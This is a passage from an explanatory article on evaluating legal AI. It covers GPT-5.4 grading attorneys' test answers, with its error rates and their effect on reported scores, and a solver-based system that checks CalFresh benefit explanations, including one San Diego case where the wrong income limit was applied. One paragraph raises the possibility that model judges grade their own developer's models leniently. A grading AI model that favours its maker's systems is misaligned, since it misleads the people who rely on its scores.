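Each question in the American test took about four hours of attorneys' time to write and review. Expert grading is also slow, and 13 models produced more than 5,000 answers, so Drozdov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 do the grading. They first compared its grades with those of three attorneys on 341 elements from 45 answers. It agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87% of the elements, while two attorneys agreed with each other on 83%.

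By that measure the model grades about as well as a lawyer, but the average hides two kinds of mistake. GPT-5.4 accepted about one in six of the elements that the attorneys had rejected, and rejected about one in ten that they had accepted. If it graded a system that gets 95% of elements right, and its mistakes followed the same pattern, it would report

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.17 ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. Grading more answers would not bring that figure closer to 95%, because the error comes from the grader and not from the size of the sample. An agency that uses a model as judge should have experts grade a random part of the same answers and correct the total accordingly. It should repeat this when either model changes.

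A model might also favour answers from its own developer's models. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that their candidate judges did not, because each one agreed least with the attorneys on models from its own company. But low agreement could equally mean that the judges were lenient towards those models. To rule that out, they would have to show whether the judges were too lenient or too harsh. The Thai test took the middle score from three judges made by different companies, which limits the influence of any one judge but not of a bias they all share.

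Judges can't correct errors in the standard they grade against. If the reference answer leaves out an exception, both a model and a careful person grading against it will pass an answer that leaves out the same exception.

### Checking an agency's explanation with a solver

Coded rules can also check decisions made by other people or systems. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that compares an agency's written explanation of a decision with the rules for CalFresh, California's version of the food assistance programme SNAP. The system needs only the explanation and the facts of the case, so it can check decisions by a caseworker, a rule engine or a language model.

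OpenAI's o1 model first translated California's CalFresh manual into logical rules, each linked to its source. For every case, it also translated the reasons in the agency's notice. A solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, then compared the reasons, the facts and the outcome with the rules. If they conflicted, the solver listed the provisions involved. A conflict means the explanation does not justify the decision, though the decision may still be right for another reason.

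In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month in a part-time job and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41. The system compared this total with the $2,082 limit and accepted the explanation. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a conflict and pointed to the income rule.

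They did the same with 50 cases from the state's register of appeal hearings, testing each with both its original outcome and the opposite one. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 97.7%.

| Type of rule (10 cases each) | Correct verdicts | Naming the right provision (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
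| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

The system was much better at detecting a conflict than at locating it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that the solver's lists consistently included the expected provision. If so, its F1 score of 0.51 on income cases means that only about one in three of the provisions it listed was the right one. An adviser preparing an appeal would still have to work out which provisions mattered.

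The test was also easier than checking real notices, because all the faulty explanations came from reversing the outcome, as if an agency had written that a man's income was too high and then approved his claim. A real notice is more likely to give a plausible but wrong reason, for example by applying an old limit, counting income that should be excluded or overlooking an exemption. The researchers chose cases that depended on a single provision and acknowledge that the results do not show how the system would perform on ordinary files. They also warn that errors in extracting the facts carry over into the check.

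The San Diego case shows how a solver could check an explanation against the wrong income limit. According to the hearing decision, the county used a limit of $1,354. The system used $2,082, which applies to households with a special status called modified categorical eligibility. The man's income was above both limits, so the choice made no difference to him. But for someone with an income of $1,700, the same explanation would be consistent with the rules under the $1,354 limit and conflict with them under the $2,082 limit. The solver would give a definite verdict either way, and someone would still have to establish which limit applied.
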